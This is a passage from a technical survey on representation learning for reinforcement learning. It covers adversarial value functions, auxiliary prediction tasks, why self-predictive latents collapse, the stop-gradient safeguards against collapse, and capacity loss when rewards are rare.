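In the two-state problem, a single feature (1, k) defines a line through the origin. The squared distance from a value function (x, y) to this line is

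(kx − y)²/(1 + k²)

The optimal value function corresponds to k = 2, which gives the feature (1, 2). This feature fits (1, 2) and its multiple (2/3, 4/3) exactly, but its squared error on (0, 2) is 0.8. Increasing k turns the line towards (0, 2) and away from (1, 2). The worst error is smallest at k = 4, where the errors on these two are equal, so the best single feature is (1, 4), with a worst squared error of 4/17 ≈ 0.24.

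This search can be limited to deterministic policies. Theorem 1 of the paper shows that the worst error always occurs at an extremal vertex, meaning a corner of the convex hull, because squared distance from a subspace is a convex function. Each corner is the value function of a deterministic policy, and Bellemare and colleagues call these corners adversarial value functions (AVFs).

Each AVF maximises a weighted sum of the state values, Σ δ(s)V(s), for some list of weights δ called the interest function. If all the weights are positive, the maximum is the optimal value function. If some are negative, the maximising policy seeks reward from some states and avoids it from others. To find out which, the weight has to be followed through the environment:

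d(s′) = δ(s′) + γ Σ d(s)T(s, s′)

where the sum is over all states s. The policy takes the best action where d is positive and the worst action where d is negative. With δ = (4, −1), for example, the maximum is (1, 2). State 2 has a negative weight of its own, but enough weight arrives from state 1 to make d(2) equal to 2, so the agent takes the best action there as well. With δ = (1, −1), d(2) is negative and the maximum is (2/3, 4/3).

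An AVF is determined by a plus or minus sign for each state, so a problem with n states has at most 2ⁿ AVFs, however many actions there are. In the two-state problem, this limit is four, the same as the number of deterministic policies. A grid with 104 states and four actions has about 4 × 10⁶² deterministic policies and at most about 2 × 10³¹ AVFs, which is still far too many to list.

Finding the AVF for one given interest function is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm is efficient in all cases. The proof translates the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every element, into a reinforcement learning problem. From each element, the agent moves to a set that contains it, then to a state with or without reward. The interest function gives each element a weight of 1 and each set a weight of −1/4. The best policy leads every element to the reward through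 as few sets as possible, which solves the set cover problem.

### From the worst case to an average

Bellemare and colleagues make the problem manageable by replacing the worst error with the average error over some distribution of value functions. Their Theorem 3 is that the best d features are then the principal components of the distribution, the d perpendicular directions that account for most of the average squared size of the value functions. (Unlike in standard principal component analysis, the mean is not subtracted first.)

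A common kind of auxiliary loss also measures this average. If an agent predicts several value functions with a linear head for each, and the encoder can produce any features of the chosen dimension, minimising the total squared error yields the principal components of those functions. By the theorem, choosing auxiliary tasks therefore means choosing which functions the latent should span.

In the two-state problem, giving equal weight to the four deterministic policies produces a feature of about (1, 3.5). Its worst squared error is 0.30, not much above the minimum of 0.24.

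A different set of tasks leads to features that depend only on transitions. For each state, the agent predicts the value of acting at random when the reward is 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. These value functions are the columns of the successor matrix for the random policy, so their principal components are the matrix's leading left singular vectors. Those vectors are the later form of proto-value functions, which Mahadevan and Maggioni first computed from a graph of neighbouring states.

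This result connects value prediction to future-state prediction, because predicting value for enough different rewards trains the encoder to represent the transition structure, and next-latent prediction can find similar features under some conditions. But proto-value functions do not depend on the agent's actual reward. In the two-state problem, the random policy's successor matrix has rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), and its first singular vector is the constant (1, 1). The table compares this feature with the others by squared error on each value function.

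| Feature | Chosen for | (0, 2) | (1, 2) | (0, 1) | (2/3, 4/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Indicator rewards, random policy | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| (1, 2) | Optimal policy | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| (1, 3.5) | Average over the four policies | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| (1, 4) | Worst policy | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to proto-value functions because most networks already have a bias unit, which supplies a constant. The two-sign problem shows a more serious difference. Every policy in that problem has the same value function, 2.17m, so the polytope is a single point and a representation needs only m to cover it. The first two proto-value functions are the constant and n.

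### A test in four rooms

Bellemare and colleagues tested these ideas in a grid of four connected rooms with 104 states and a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the top right corner. They drew 1,000 random interest functions, searched for the corresponding AVFs by gradient ascent on the policy, and trained a small network with 16 features to predict all the AVFs. For comparison, they trained other networks on the value function of the random policy and on the value functions of 1,000 random deterministic policies.

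The features trained on AVFs picked out rooms, parts of rooms and paths between distant states. Features trained on the random policy's value function captured little more than distance to the goal. Those trained on the value functions of the 1,000 random deterministic policies were even worse, because almost none of these policies reach the goal, so their value functions are zero nearly everywhere. Training on many tasks is not enough if most of them are uninformative.

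To test control, the researchers froze the features and let an agent learn a policy with a version of Sarsa that used the exact transition probabilities. They compared AVF features, proto-value functions and features trained on the random policy's value function, with different numbers of features and 20 runs each. The agent did not learn a good policy from the features trained on the single value function, even with more features. AVF features and proto-value functions performed similarly, and using more AVFs as tasks improved the result.

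The experiment supports training on a varied set of value functions, but it gives no clear reason to prefer AVFs. Proto-value functions did about as well with only 104 implicit tasks and no knowledge of the reward. Computing the AVFs also required a table of all states and an exact model, and the researchers say their algorithm has limited practical relevance in that form.

### The policies an agent passes through

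Dabney, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Value-Improvement Path* that representing the whole polytope may be too demanding, because an encoder has limited capacity and a learning agent would never follow most policies. Bellemare and colleagues had anticipated the worry about uninteresting policies. They replied that the worst error depends only on AVFs, which come from purposeful policies rather than random ones. This is only a partial answer, because a policy's purpose may be to avoid reward. In the two-state problem, the best feature is (1, 4) instead of (1, 2) because of the value function (0, 2), whose policy stays in the unrewarded state once it gets there.

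Dabney and colleagues propose that a representation cover only the value-improvement path, a sequence of value functions in which each is at least as high as the previous one in every state and the final one is optimal. Policy iteration, which alternates between computing a policy's value function and switching to the actions that look best under it, produces such a path. For a fixed discount factor, the number of steps in policy iteration grows only polynomially with the numbers of states and actions.

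Policy iteration in the two-state problem goes directly from the value function (0, 1) to (1, 2). The best single feature for these two value functions is (1, 3), with a worst squared error of 0.10. The feature (1, 4) has a worst squared error of 0.24 on the same two, so choosing the feature without regard to the other policies cuts the error by more than half.

They also prove a guarantee for policy iteration with approximate values. If the features can fit every value function on the approximate path to within ε, the error of the policies it eventually produces is at most

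2γε/(1 − γ)²

This is a loose bound, equal to 180ε at γ = 0.9, but it requires accuracy only along the path.

Because the agent does not know the rest of its path in advance, Dabney and colleagues train the encoder to predict the values of the agent's recent policies, or of mixtures of its past policies, hoping that features suited to earlier value functions will also suit later ones. They added these tasks to a Double DQN agent and trained it on 57 Atari games for 200 million frames each. They saved the network every 2 million frames and measured how well a linear head on each saved encoder could fit the value functions from up to 15 saves earlier or later.

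The methods whose features fitted future value functions best generally had the highest final scores. The two tasks based on past policies did best overall, and the augmented agent achieved about twice the baseline's mean and median scores. These results come from three runs per game, and the better fit may not have caused the higher scores, since something else about a method could improve both.

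In some games where exploration is especially difficult, however, predicting the optimal values for randomly generated rewards did best. This suggests a stronger reply to the objection about wasted capacity. If an agent has not yet found any reward, the value functions of all its past policies look like zero, so predicting them gives the encoder no information about where the agent will need to go.

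Covering all policies is also a reasonable aim when the reward will be known only later. *Proto Successor Measure* (Agarwal, Sikchi and colleagues, 2024) proves that affine combinations of the same set of basis functions can express the visits of any policy. The agent learns this basis without rewards, then, when given a new reward, searches for the weights that correspond to the best policy.

### Random rewards when the real reward is rare

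The case with no reward can be worked out in detail. Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, analyse an encoder that supports a very large number of linear value heads, all trained by TD learning. They fix the heads' weights at random values and let only the features change. If the reward is zero everywhere and the heads all predict the agent's value function, the matrix of features Φ changes over training time t according to

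dΦ/dt = −(I − γT)Φ

The part of the features along an eigenvector of T with eigenvalue λ then shrinks at a rate of 1 − γλ. In the two-sign problem, the rates are 0.1 for the constant, 0.19 for n, 0.46 for m and 0.514 for mn. The persistent functions shrink most slowly, so two features come to resemble mixtures of the constant and n. TD learning therefore gives the encoder information about the transitions even without reward, but it also shrinks the features towards zero, which is a form of collapse.

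If each head instead predicts the value of its own randomly generated reward, the features converge to (I − γT)⁻¹Z, where Z is a matrix of random numbers. These features are random mixtures of the columns of the successor matrix, so they do not vanish. If the random rewards are independent from state to state, the average squared size of each eigenvector's component in the two-sign problem is proportional to the square of the corresponding eigenvalue of the successor matrix: 100 for the constant, 27.7 for n, 4.7 for m and 3.8 for mn. Leaving out the constant, n accounts for 77 per cent of the variation and m for 13 per cent. The features therefore keep some information about m but still give most weight to the distractor, n.

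Lyle and Rowland show that the leading directions in these mixtures are the best choice on average if the reward is unknown and equally likely to point in any direction.

These results depend on fixing the weights of the heads. In a four-room grid where the heads also learned, one feature at first resembled a smooth eigenvector but later settled on the least smooth one, which has the most negative eigenvalue. Ordinary joint training may therefore produce quite different features.

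They also tested random rewards as an auxiliary task for Double DQN on five Atari games and on a harder version of *Pong* that hides negative rewards. The task generally helped when rewards were rare, most notably in *Montezuma's Revenge*, as the theory suggested. It also improved results in games with frequent rewards, which they had not expected, though training was unstable in *Seaquest*.

### Features learned by bootstrapping

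Theorem 3 assumes that the agent knows the true values it is trying to predict, or can estimate them from complete returns, as Monte Carlo methods do. Agents usually train auxiliary value predictions by TD learning instead. Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, found that using TD learning changes which features the encoder learns, even when the tasks are the same.

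The analysis assumes that the heads are always at the linear TD solution for the current features. With one indicator reward per state and all states equally common, full-rank features can be a stationary point of training only if they span an invariant subspace of the transition matrix T, meaning that they can linearly predict their own expected values at the next state. If T has a full set of real eigenvectors, only the invariant subspace with the largest eigenvalues can be stable. Monte Carlo training on the same tasks gives the left singular vectors of the successor matrix with the largest singular values.

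The two sets of features are the same if the transition matrix is symmetric, as in the two-sign problem. In the two-state problem, the transition matrix under the optimal policy is not symmetric, because the agent moves from state 1 to state 2 but never back. With a single feature, TD learning learns the constant feature (1, 1), while Monte Carlo training learns about (1, 1.62).

Some environments have no suitable subspace. If three states follow one another in a cycle, T has one real eigenvector and a pair of complex ones, and no two-dimensional invariant subspace contains the real eigenvector. The subspace spanned by an encoder with two features then keeps rotating. Le Lan and colleagues prove that this does not worsen the main value estimate on average over possible rewards, because all the subspaces in the rotation are equally good for it.

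Neither kind of feature is always better for learning the main value function. In a four-state room, the researchers found that invariant features gave TD learning a lower error than singular vectors as the dynamics became less symmetric. The two-state problem under its optimal policy gives the opposite result. The squared errors of the TD solutions for the two indicator rewards sum to 2.00 with the invariant feature (1, 1) and 1.35 with the singular vector (1, 1.62).

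They then pretrained encoders on different sets of rewards in the four-room grid and in Mountain Car, where an agent must drive an underpowered car up a hill. Pretraining made a DQN agent learn faster in both. The two best sets of rewards reflected the environment's dynamics. One used the singular vectors of the successor matrix, and the other used clusters of states that a predictive method had placed close together.

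### From small grids to Atari

Random predictions can be enough to train an encoder for much larger problems. Zheng, Veeriah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions*, generated general value functions that predict random features of future observations after random sequences of actions. As auxiliary tasks, these performed about as well as carefully designed ones in Atari games and in DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional tasks. When the researchers blocked the main task's gradient so that only the random predictions trained the encoder, the agent still outperformed a standard actor-critic agent trained end to end.

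*Proto-Value Networks* (Farebrother, Greaves and colleagues, 2023) extended proto-value functions to Atari. States rarely repeat exactly in a video game, so a reward for reaching one particular state would almost always be zero. Instead, each task gives a reward of 1 in any state belonging to a set. A randomly initialised network defines the set, with a threshold adjusted so that the set covers a chosen fraction of states. The encoder learns from recorded play to predict the value of each reward under the random policy, without using the game's own rewards.

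The researchers then froze the encoder and trained only a linear value head for 3.75 million steps. On many of the 46 games, its scores were comparable to DQN's after 50 million steps. Across all the games, the encoder did better than encoders pretrained by imitating recorded actions, by predicting values for another kind of random reward, or by self-predictive representations (SPR), which predicts future latents. The comparison does not show that proto-value networks are a better auxiliary task than SPR, because none of the encoders was trained on the pretraining task and the main task together.

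Assigning images to sets by an arbitrary code that ignores visual similarity made the results much worse. So did changing the tasks to predict the values of the best policy for each random reward instead of those of the random policy. Farebrother and colleagues attribute the second result to the difficulty of learning optimal values from recorded data.

In tests on five games, the smallest networks learned their best features from ten or fewer tasks. Making the networks eight times wider raised the best number to between 50 and 100. Adding tasks beyond the best number made performance worse, and Farebrother and colleagues could not explain why. Under Theorem 3, adding more random sets would bring an encoder's features closer to the singular vectors of the full successor matrix, but the theorem assumes that the encoder can represent any function.

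## Why next-latent prediction can collapse, and the training rules that prevent it

Next-latent prediction can collapse because the agent also learns the latents it is trained to predict. If the latent is the same for every state, a prediction head that outputs that constant is always right, and the loss is zero, its minimum. By contrast, when an agent predicts the values of invented rewards, those rewards determine the correct answers.

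### Zero loss without information

An encoder can also collapse partially, by losing only some of its dimensions. In the two-sign problem, the latent (m, n) has a total prediction error of 0.64 + 0.19 = 0.83. The latent (n, n) has an error of only 0.38, but it stores n twice and omits m. Shrinking the features also lowers the loss, since the latent 0.1m carries the same information as m with a hundredth of the error.

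Full-size networks learn these shortcuts. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a planning system that learns from pixels by predicting its next latent, with a penalty that pushes the distribution of latents towards a Gaussian. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) reports that removing this penalty reduced the prediction error by a factor of more than 10,000, to about 0.000002, but lowered the success rates on four control tasks from 92 to 2 per cent, 88 to 40, 55.6 to 18 and 74 to 48. Most of these rates come from a single run of 50 episodes, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain.

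Predicting observations or rewards doesn't have this flaw, because the encoder cannot change the target. In the two-sign problem, a constant latent leaves an error of 2 in predicting the next pair of signs, compared with 0.83 for a latent that keeps both. It leaves an error of 1 in predicting the reward, compared with zero for the latent m. TD learning falls in between, because its target includes both the agent's own estimate, which the agent can alter, and the reward, which it cannot. When the reward is zero everywhere, it no longer prevents collapse, which is why the features shrank in Lyle and Rowland's analysis.

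*Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning* (2026) proves that a constant latent, the trivial solution, still gives the lowest possible loss when a stop-gradient is added, because the stop-gradient changes the gradient of the loss but not its value. A low training loss is therefore not evidence of a good latent. If a stop-gradient helps, it must steer training away from trivial solutions even though they minimize the loss.

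### Why the features cannot merge

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that it can do this in a model with two matrices. The matrix Φ lists the k features of every state, and training can change each entry freely. The matrix F is a linear prediction head, so the predicted next features are ΦF. The policy is fixed and the reward plays no part. Training follows two rules:

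1. The prediction head is always optimal for the current features. If all states are equally common, this makes F = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀTΦ, the least-squares fit from the linear theory.
2. The features follow the gradient of the prediction loss, with a stop-gradient on the target.

In the limit of very small steps, and leaving out a constant factor, the features then change over training time t according to

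dΦ/dt = (TΦ − ΦF)Fᵀ

The bracket is Δ_Φ, the feature error in Parr and colleagues' formula. The errors of a least-squares fit are uncorrelated with its inputs, so ΦᵀΔ_Φ = 0. Multiplying the equation by Φᵀ therefore gives Φᵀ(dΦ/dt) = 0, and

d(ΦᵀΦ)/dt = (dΦ/dt)ᵀΦ + Φᵀ(dΦ/dt) = 0

The matrix ΦᵀΦ stays constant throughout training (Theorem 1 of the paper). Its entries are the squares and products of the features, summed over states, so they fix the length of each feature and the angle between any two. Training can therefore only rotate the features together, so features that start out different cannot merge, and none can shrink to zero.

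For the single feature m + n, F is 0.75 and the feature error is −0.15(m − n). Training adds a small multiple of this error to the feature. The error is at a right angle to m + n, because (m + n)(m − n) averages to zero over the four states, so the feature keeps its length and turns away from m, towards n.

The feature cn, where c is its size, shows what each rule does. Its prediction error is 0.19c², so without a stop-gradient, training would steadily shrink c. With a stop-gradient and the optimal head, F = 0.9, the gradient is zero and c does not change. If the head is wrong, c changes even with a stop-gradient. Training shrinks c when F = 0.95, because the predictions are too large, and makes it grow when F = 0.85.

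The theorem still allows a constant feature, because Tang and colleagues compute ΦᵀΦ, which they call the covariance matrix, without subtracting the features' means. In the two-sign problem, an encoder with a single feature would normally learn a constant feature, which is full collapse. With more features, the constant can take up only one dimension.

The researchers tested both rules on 100 random problems with 20 states and two features. They started the features at right angles and measured collapse by the absolute cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 at a right angle and 1 when they point along the same line. The cosine stayed near zero when the researchers followed both rules. It rose when they let the gradient flow into the target, and also when they kept the stop-gradient but added random noise to the optimal head, with more noise causing a larger rise. Because the cosine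 ignores length, this test would miss features that shrink without aligning.

Practical agents don't solve for the optimal head at every step, but Tang and colleagues suggest that the rule still holds approximately because the head is usually much smaller than the encoder and can learn faster. Their proof also covers some other losses, including absolute error. Bagatella and colleagues extended the proof to their long-horizon loss, whose target includes both a latent and the head's own prediction. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a simple model of classification, where adding a shared projection head and a stop-gradient makes solutions without collapse possible.

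### Where the rotation leads

A second theorem describes which features training moves towards. It assumes that T is symmetric, that all states are equally common, and that the features start orthonormal, meaning at right angles and of unit length. Training then never lowers the trace objective

f = Trace(FᵀF)

which is the sum of the squared entries of F. If the features are eigenvectors of T, f is the sum of their squared eigenvalues. The k eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues therefore maximise it, as does any other orthonormal set that spans the same functions.

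Under the same assumptions, if we scale each feature to an average square of 1, the prediction loss is k − f, so raising the trace lowers the loss without shrinking or merging the features. The two-sign problem has a symmetric transition matrix, so we can compare pairs of features directly. The last column gives the root-mean-square error in value when the reward is m.

| Features | Trace objective | Prediction loss | Value error |
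|---|---|---|---|
| constant, n | 1.81 | 0.19 | 2.17 |
| constant, m | 1.36 | 0.64 | 0 |
| constant, mn | 1.29 | 0.71 | 2.17 |
| m, n | 1.17 | 0.83 | 0 |

An encoder trained only on prediction learns the constant and n, a pair that has not collapsed but is useless for estimating value. Even an encoder that starts very close to {constant, m} will move away from it, because a small amount of n mixed into m grows at a rate of 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.18. A small amount of m mixed into n decays at a rate of 0.27.

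In *When does Self-Prediction help?*, Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues (2024) proved that this kind of instability does not depend on symmetry. If T has a full set of eigenvectors with positive real eigenvalues, every invariant subspace is unstable except the one with the k largest eigenvalues. The features in that subspace are the same ones that Le Lan and colleagues found for TD learning with one indicator reward per state. Voelcker and colleagues also describe a worst case that includes the two-sign problem. A distracting process runs independently of the process that determines reward, and changes more slowly. The distractor's eigenvectors then fill the latent, and the features can express only the average reward.

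Networks trained on images show a similar bias. *Predictive Closure* (2026) discusses several cases from other researchers' work. In one, a small pattern added to the observations took up most of the latent when it stayed fixed within each sequence, but the encoder discarded it when it changed at random at every step. In another, a model of *Pong* encoded the slowly changing score and suppressed the ball. In a third, a random visual cue determined which action would earn a reward, yet the cue could barely be recovered from the latent. The linear theory predicts this last result, because a cue redrawn at random at every step has an eigenvalue of zero and adds nothing to the trace.

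### Limits of the two theorems

Training can stop before it maximizes the trace. Any set of k eigenvectors is a stationary point, and there can be others. Tang and colleagues give an example with two states, each of which moves to the other with probability 0.9, so the eigenvalues are 1 and −0.8. With one feature, the optimal head F is exactly 0 for some mixtures of the two eigenvectors. Training stops at these mixtures because the encoder's gradient is multiplied by F.

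The paper states that an encoder starting near the second eigenvector ends at one of these mixtures, but its own theorem rules this out, because training cannot lower the trace, which is 0.64 at the second eigenvector and zero at the mixtures. The encoder instead returns to the second eigenvector and stays there, although the constant has a higher trace. *PEIRA* (2026) finds this pattern in general for a related form of self-prediction. Stable solutions can combine eigenvectors with the highest positive and the most negative eigenvalues in different proportions, so the starting point can affect which features the encoder learns.

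If T is not symmetric, the trace can fall during training. In simulations of 100 random problems, the trace usually still rose well above its initial value, but it fell at times in some runs and did not always approach the maximum.

Real training also takes steps of finite size. When Tang and colleagues raised the step size from 0.01 to 10, and reduced the number of steps to match, the two features ended up closer to each other. Even when a finite step is in the right direction, it slightly changes the features' lengths and the angles between them, and these changes accumulate.

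A learning agent also changes its policy, which changes the transition matrix. The first theorem still holds, because its proof requires only that the head be optimal at each moment, but the second does not, because the trace objective changes with the policy. *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the features that maximise this objective change too.

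### Predicting in both directions

Tang and colleagues handle asymmetric transitions by using two encoders, φ and χ. One prediction head takes φ(s) and predicts χ(s′), the second encoder's features for the next state. The other takes χ(s′) and predicts φ(s) backwards in time. Both losses have a stop-gradient on the target, and both heads are always optimal. The proof of the first theorem then applies to each encoder separately, so neither can collapse.

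Training the two encoders together increases a version of the trace objective, which reaches its maximum when φ captures the top k left singular vectors of T and χ captures the corresponding right ones. T no longer has to be symmetric, but its columns must each sum to 1, as its rows do, so that the reversed transitions also form a valid transition matrix.

A three-state example shows why one encoder may not be enough. States 1 and 2 each lead to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability, and state 3 always leads to state 1. States 1 and 2 have the same future, so the leading left singular vectors have equal entries for them. States 2 and 3 have the same past, so the leading right singular vectors have equal entries for those two. A single encoder has to trade off one grouping against the other. In 100 runs from random starting points, the trace objective for one encoder mostly stayed near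 its initial value, while the objective for two encoders rose steadily.

φ is the useful half for value estimation. Behzadian and colleagues' error bound applies to the left singular vectors, which are hard to learn by themselves.

The researchers also added backward prediction to BYOL-RL, an agent that already predicted future latents, and trained it on 30 three-dimensional tasks at once. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance, scores on some tasks improved by as much as 0.4, but about as many tasks got worse as got better, and the two agents performed about equally well overall. Bidirectional prediction has better guarantees in the linear model, but this experiment gives little reason to expect a general improvement in practice.

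### Eigenvectors, singular vectors and the form of the observation

Agents can obtain left singular vectors more simply by predicting the next observation. Voelcker and colleagues add a linear decoder so that the model predicts the next observation from k features. If each state has its own separate input, the best features span the same space as the k leading left singular vectors of T. Latent prediction instead finds eigenvectors, which can differ from the singular vectors if T is not symmetric. Singular vectors give the best approximation to T when nothing is known about the reward, so they expect observation prediction to produce better features than latent prediction when it is the only training signal.

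Real observations do not give each state a separate input. Some states look alike, and some details are more prominent than others. An invertible matrix O, whose rows are the observations of the states, represents this. The features of all states are then OΦ, where Φ now contains the encoder's weights.

In the latent loss, O appears only in the product OΦ. If Φ is a stationary point without O, then O⁻¹Φ is a stationary point with O, and it gives each state the same features that Φ gave it without O. The stable solutions of latent prediction therefore do not depend on how the environment presents its states.

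In observation prediction, O also appears by itself in the target, TO, so changing the observations changes which features are best. (The paper identifies them with singular vectors of O⁻¹TO, which is correct if O is a rotation. In general, the least-squares problem makes the states' features the left singular vectors of TO.)

In the two-sign problem, suppose a latent can hold only one sign, and the display doubles the strength of m, so that the observation is (2m, n). The total error in predicting the next observation is then 4 + 0.19 = 4.19 if the latent keeps n, and 4 × 0.64 + 1 = 3.56 if it keeps m. Observation prediction therefore switches to m, which happens to be the right choice for value. Latent prediction still favours n because it is insensitive to the form of the observation. This insensitivity helps when a display exaggerates irrelevant detail but hurts when it emphasises what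 matters.

This result describes only where training ends up. Voelcker and colleagues point out that O can still affect training with finite steps, and scrambling the observations harmed latent prediction in their MinAtar experiments.

### Safeguards beyond the stop-gradient

Tang and colleagues found that training in the linear model behaved much the same whether or not the targets came from a slowly changing, moving-average copy of the encoder. When that copy was frozen at its random starting values, the trace objective still improved, but the improvement was smaller and more erratic.

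Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models*, found that a stop-gradient and a slow target together did not keep the latents sufficiently varied. They were training features for agents that must handle rewards they have never seen. The encoder did not collapse completely, but the average cosine similarity between the latents of different states rose during training. (Tang and colleagues compared features across states, whereas this measure compares states across features.) Their remedy scales every latent to length √d, where d is its number of dimensions, and adds the penalty

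‖E[φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ] − I‖²

which is zero when the features are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1. A weight of 0.01 was enough to prevent the rise in similarity, and it gave significantly higher returns than no penalty over four runs. A weight of 1 worked best.

This penalty has the same gap as the first theorem. It does not subtract the mean, so the constant and n satisfy it exactly. *JEPA for RL* (2025) penalises low variance, which is measured after subtracting the mean. During collapse, the variance of the latents within a batch fell below 0.0000001, and the penalty shrinks as this variance rises, up to a limit of 1. But the penalty averages the variance over all dimensions, so one dimension that varies a lot can make up for another that doesn't vary at all. Other methods penalise both low variance in each dimension and correlation between dimensions. The Gaussian penalty in *LeWorldModel*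 likewise favours latents with zero mean, equal variances and no correlations, and it replaces both the stop-gradient and the slow target.

These differences affect which features the encoder keeps. For each condition, the table lists the features with the lowest prediction loss in the two-sign problem when the encoder satisfies that condition exactly.

| Condition on the latent | One feature | Two features |
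|---|---|---|
| Average squares of 1 and no overlap, mean not subtracted | constant | constant, n |
| Average variance of 1 across dimensions | n | n only |
| Zero mean, variance of 1 in each dimension, no correlation | n | n, m |

With two features, only the last condition leaves one free for m, because it rules out both a constant feature and a second copy of n. But none of the conditions depends on the reward, and a second slow distractor would displace m again.

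If a penalty already prevents collapse, letting the gradient into the target can help. *The Content-Geometry Tradeoff in World Models* (2026) tests this with an encoder that observes a point moving around a circle as 32 noisy numbers. In a short recording, some noise appears predictable by chance. An encoder trained with a stop-gradient could pick out those noise directions, especially when the point moved fast. A regulariser without a stop-gradient removed them at every recording length, because it also penalises the part of the target that the head cannot predict.

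In contrastive losses, like the one in Wang and colleagues' maze agents, the prediction must not match certain other latents, called negatives. The choice of negatives influences which features the encoder learns. If they come from other recordings, the encoder can succeed by identifying the recording, for example from lighting that stays the same throughout. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) instead takes the negatives from the same recording, so that slow background noise is common to all the candidates and does not help to tell them apart. This works if the recording covers a wide enough range of states, but the method would also discard a slow feature that determined the reward.

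*No Gaussian Required* (2026) applies the contrastive test to actions. An extra head sees two successive latents and has to pick out the action that linked them from among the other actions in the batch. It can't do this if all latents are the same. The method needs no stop-gradient, slow target or Gaussian penalty, but it needs actions with distinguishable effects. In the two-sign problem every action has the same effect, so the test would give the encoder nothing to learn from.

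Even when a safeguard prevents collapse, distances between latents may have little practical meaning. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) compares encoders on images of a cup in 200 positions, upright and tipped over. A slow target, a penalty on variance and covariance, and *LeWorldModel*'s Gaussian penalty all prevented collapse, but all three left the latents of tipped and upright cups mixed together. A planner that chooses actions by the distance between a predicted latent and the goal's latent may therefore treat a tipped cup as close to an upright one. The paper instead proposes training the distances directly to reflect how likely the agent is to reach one state from another.

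## What the value loss adds when the two are trained together

The safeguards against collapse do not depend on the reward, so in the two-sign problem they cannot make an encoder prefer m to the distractor n. The value loss does depend on the reward, and in most agents it trains the same encoder. That would explain Wang and colleagues' claim that joint training prevents collapse, which they state in a single sentence. The argument behind it seems to have three steps:

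1. States that share a latent also share a value estimate, because the latent is the value head's only input.
2. If the correct values of those states differ, the value loss is higher than it needs to be.
3. Training minimises the joint loss, so it separates the states.

Step 1 always holds. Step 2 depends on the rewards the agent has received. Step 3 depends on the weight λ and on whether training finds the minimum.

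### What the value loss can tell apart

The table compares three encoders for the two-sign problem. The value loss is the average squared Bellman error of the linear TD solution. Both losses leave out the randomness of the next state.

| Features | Prediction loss | Value loss if the reward is m | Value loss if every reward is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| constant, n | 0 | 1 | 0 |
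| constant, m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These encoders all have the same prediction loss. When the reward is m, {constant, m} has the lowest value loss. If every reward so far has been zero, all three encoders fit the values perfectly, and a fully collapsed encoder does as well as any other.

(A training run would log different numbers. With sampled next states, the value loss is 1 for the constant encoder and 2.45 for {constant, m}, because the targets become noisy once the value estimates vary. Training still favours {constant, m}, since it treats the targets as constants and their noise does not affect the average gradient.)

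The value loss therefore preserves only the distinctions needed to represent the current values. In the two-sign problem, it preserves m, but the other feature could be a constant, a second copy of m or the distractor n.

Even when reward is rare, the value loss can make the encoder distinguish many states once the agent has found the reward. In Wang and colleagues' maze, only reaching the goal earns a reward, but with a discount of 0.99 the best achievable value is about 0.91 ten steps from the goal and 0.83 twenty steps away. Merging cells at those two distances would increase the value loss. The encoder could merge two cells with the same four action values without increasing this loss, although an agent with a different goal might need to tell them apart.

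### Capacity loss when rewards are rare

Before the first reward, the value loss can do harm. In Lyle and Rowland's analysis, value heads that all fit a value of zero shrink the features towards zero. *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and Dabney, 2022) tests for this effect in agents that play Atari games by measuring the feature rank. This is the number of singular values above a small threshold, such as 0.01, after dividing the matrix of latents by the square root of the number of sampled states. In the two-sign problem, the latent (m, n) has a feature rank of 2 and (n, n) has a rank of 1. Shrinking (m, n) by a factor of 1,000 reduces its rank to zero, so the measure detects shrinking as well as merging.

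Feature rank was higher in *Pong*, where rewards are frequent, than in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where they are rare. The largest collapse was in QR-DQN, an agent whose many outputs predict different quantiles of the return. Without rewards, all these outputs fit the same target of zero. Small features are especially risky in networks with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. A unit whose input is always negative receives no gradient and may never recover.

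In games where Rainbow, a stronger relative of DQN, stayed below human level, agents with a low feature rank scored less than half the average human score, and those with a high rank tended to do better. The correlation doesn't show which causes which, because finding rewards also raises the rank. A single run on a version of *Pong* without negative rewards is more suggestive, since the features collapsed and the agent solved the game only after they had recovered.

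Frequent rewards do not remove the problem entirely. The value function changes as the policy improves, and an encoder that has discarded distinctions that weren't needed to predict the old values may be slow to fit the new ones. Lyle and colleagues took copies of agents saved during training and trained each for a fixed number of steps to match the outputs of random networks. Copies saved later matched the outputs modestly less well in most games, including games with frequent rewards. Lyle and colleagues call this decline capacity loss.

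Their remedy, Initial Feature Regularization (InFeR), is an auxiliary loss whose targets do not depend on the reward or on the current encoder. It adds ten linear heads and trains each to output 100 times what it output at the start of training. The targets are arbitrary, but a constant latent cannot fit them. InFeR greatly improved the scores of both Rainbow and Double DQN in *Montezuma's Revenge* without changing how they explored. It slowed learning in some other games, such as *Asteroids*, but doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced or removed the slowdown in the games where the researchers tested it.

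Random-reward prediction had already helped in Lyle and Rowland's tests on *Montezuma's Revenge*, and it also raised the feature rank in that game. But Lyle and colleagues report that it can hurt in complex games with frequent rewards. They suspect that the random rewards interfere with the real objective.

### Whether prediction disturbs a good solution

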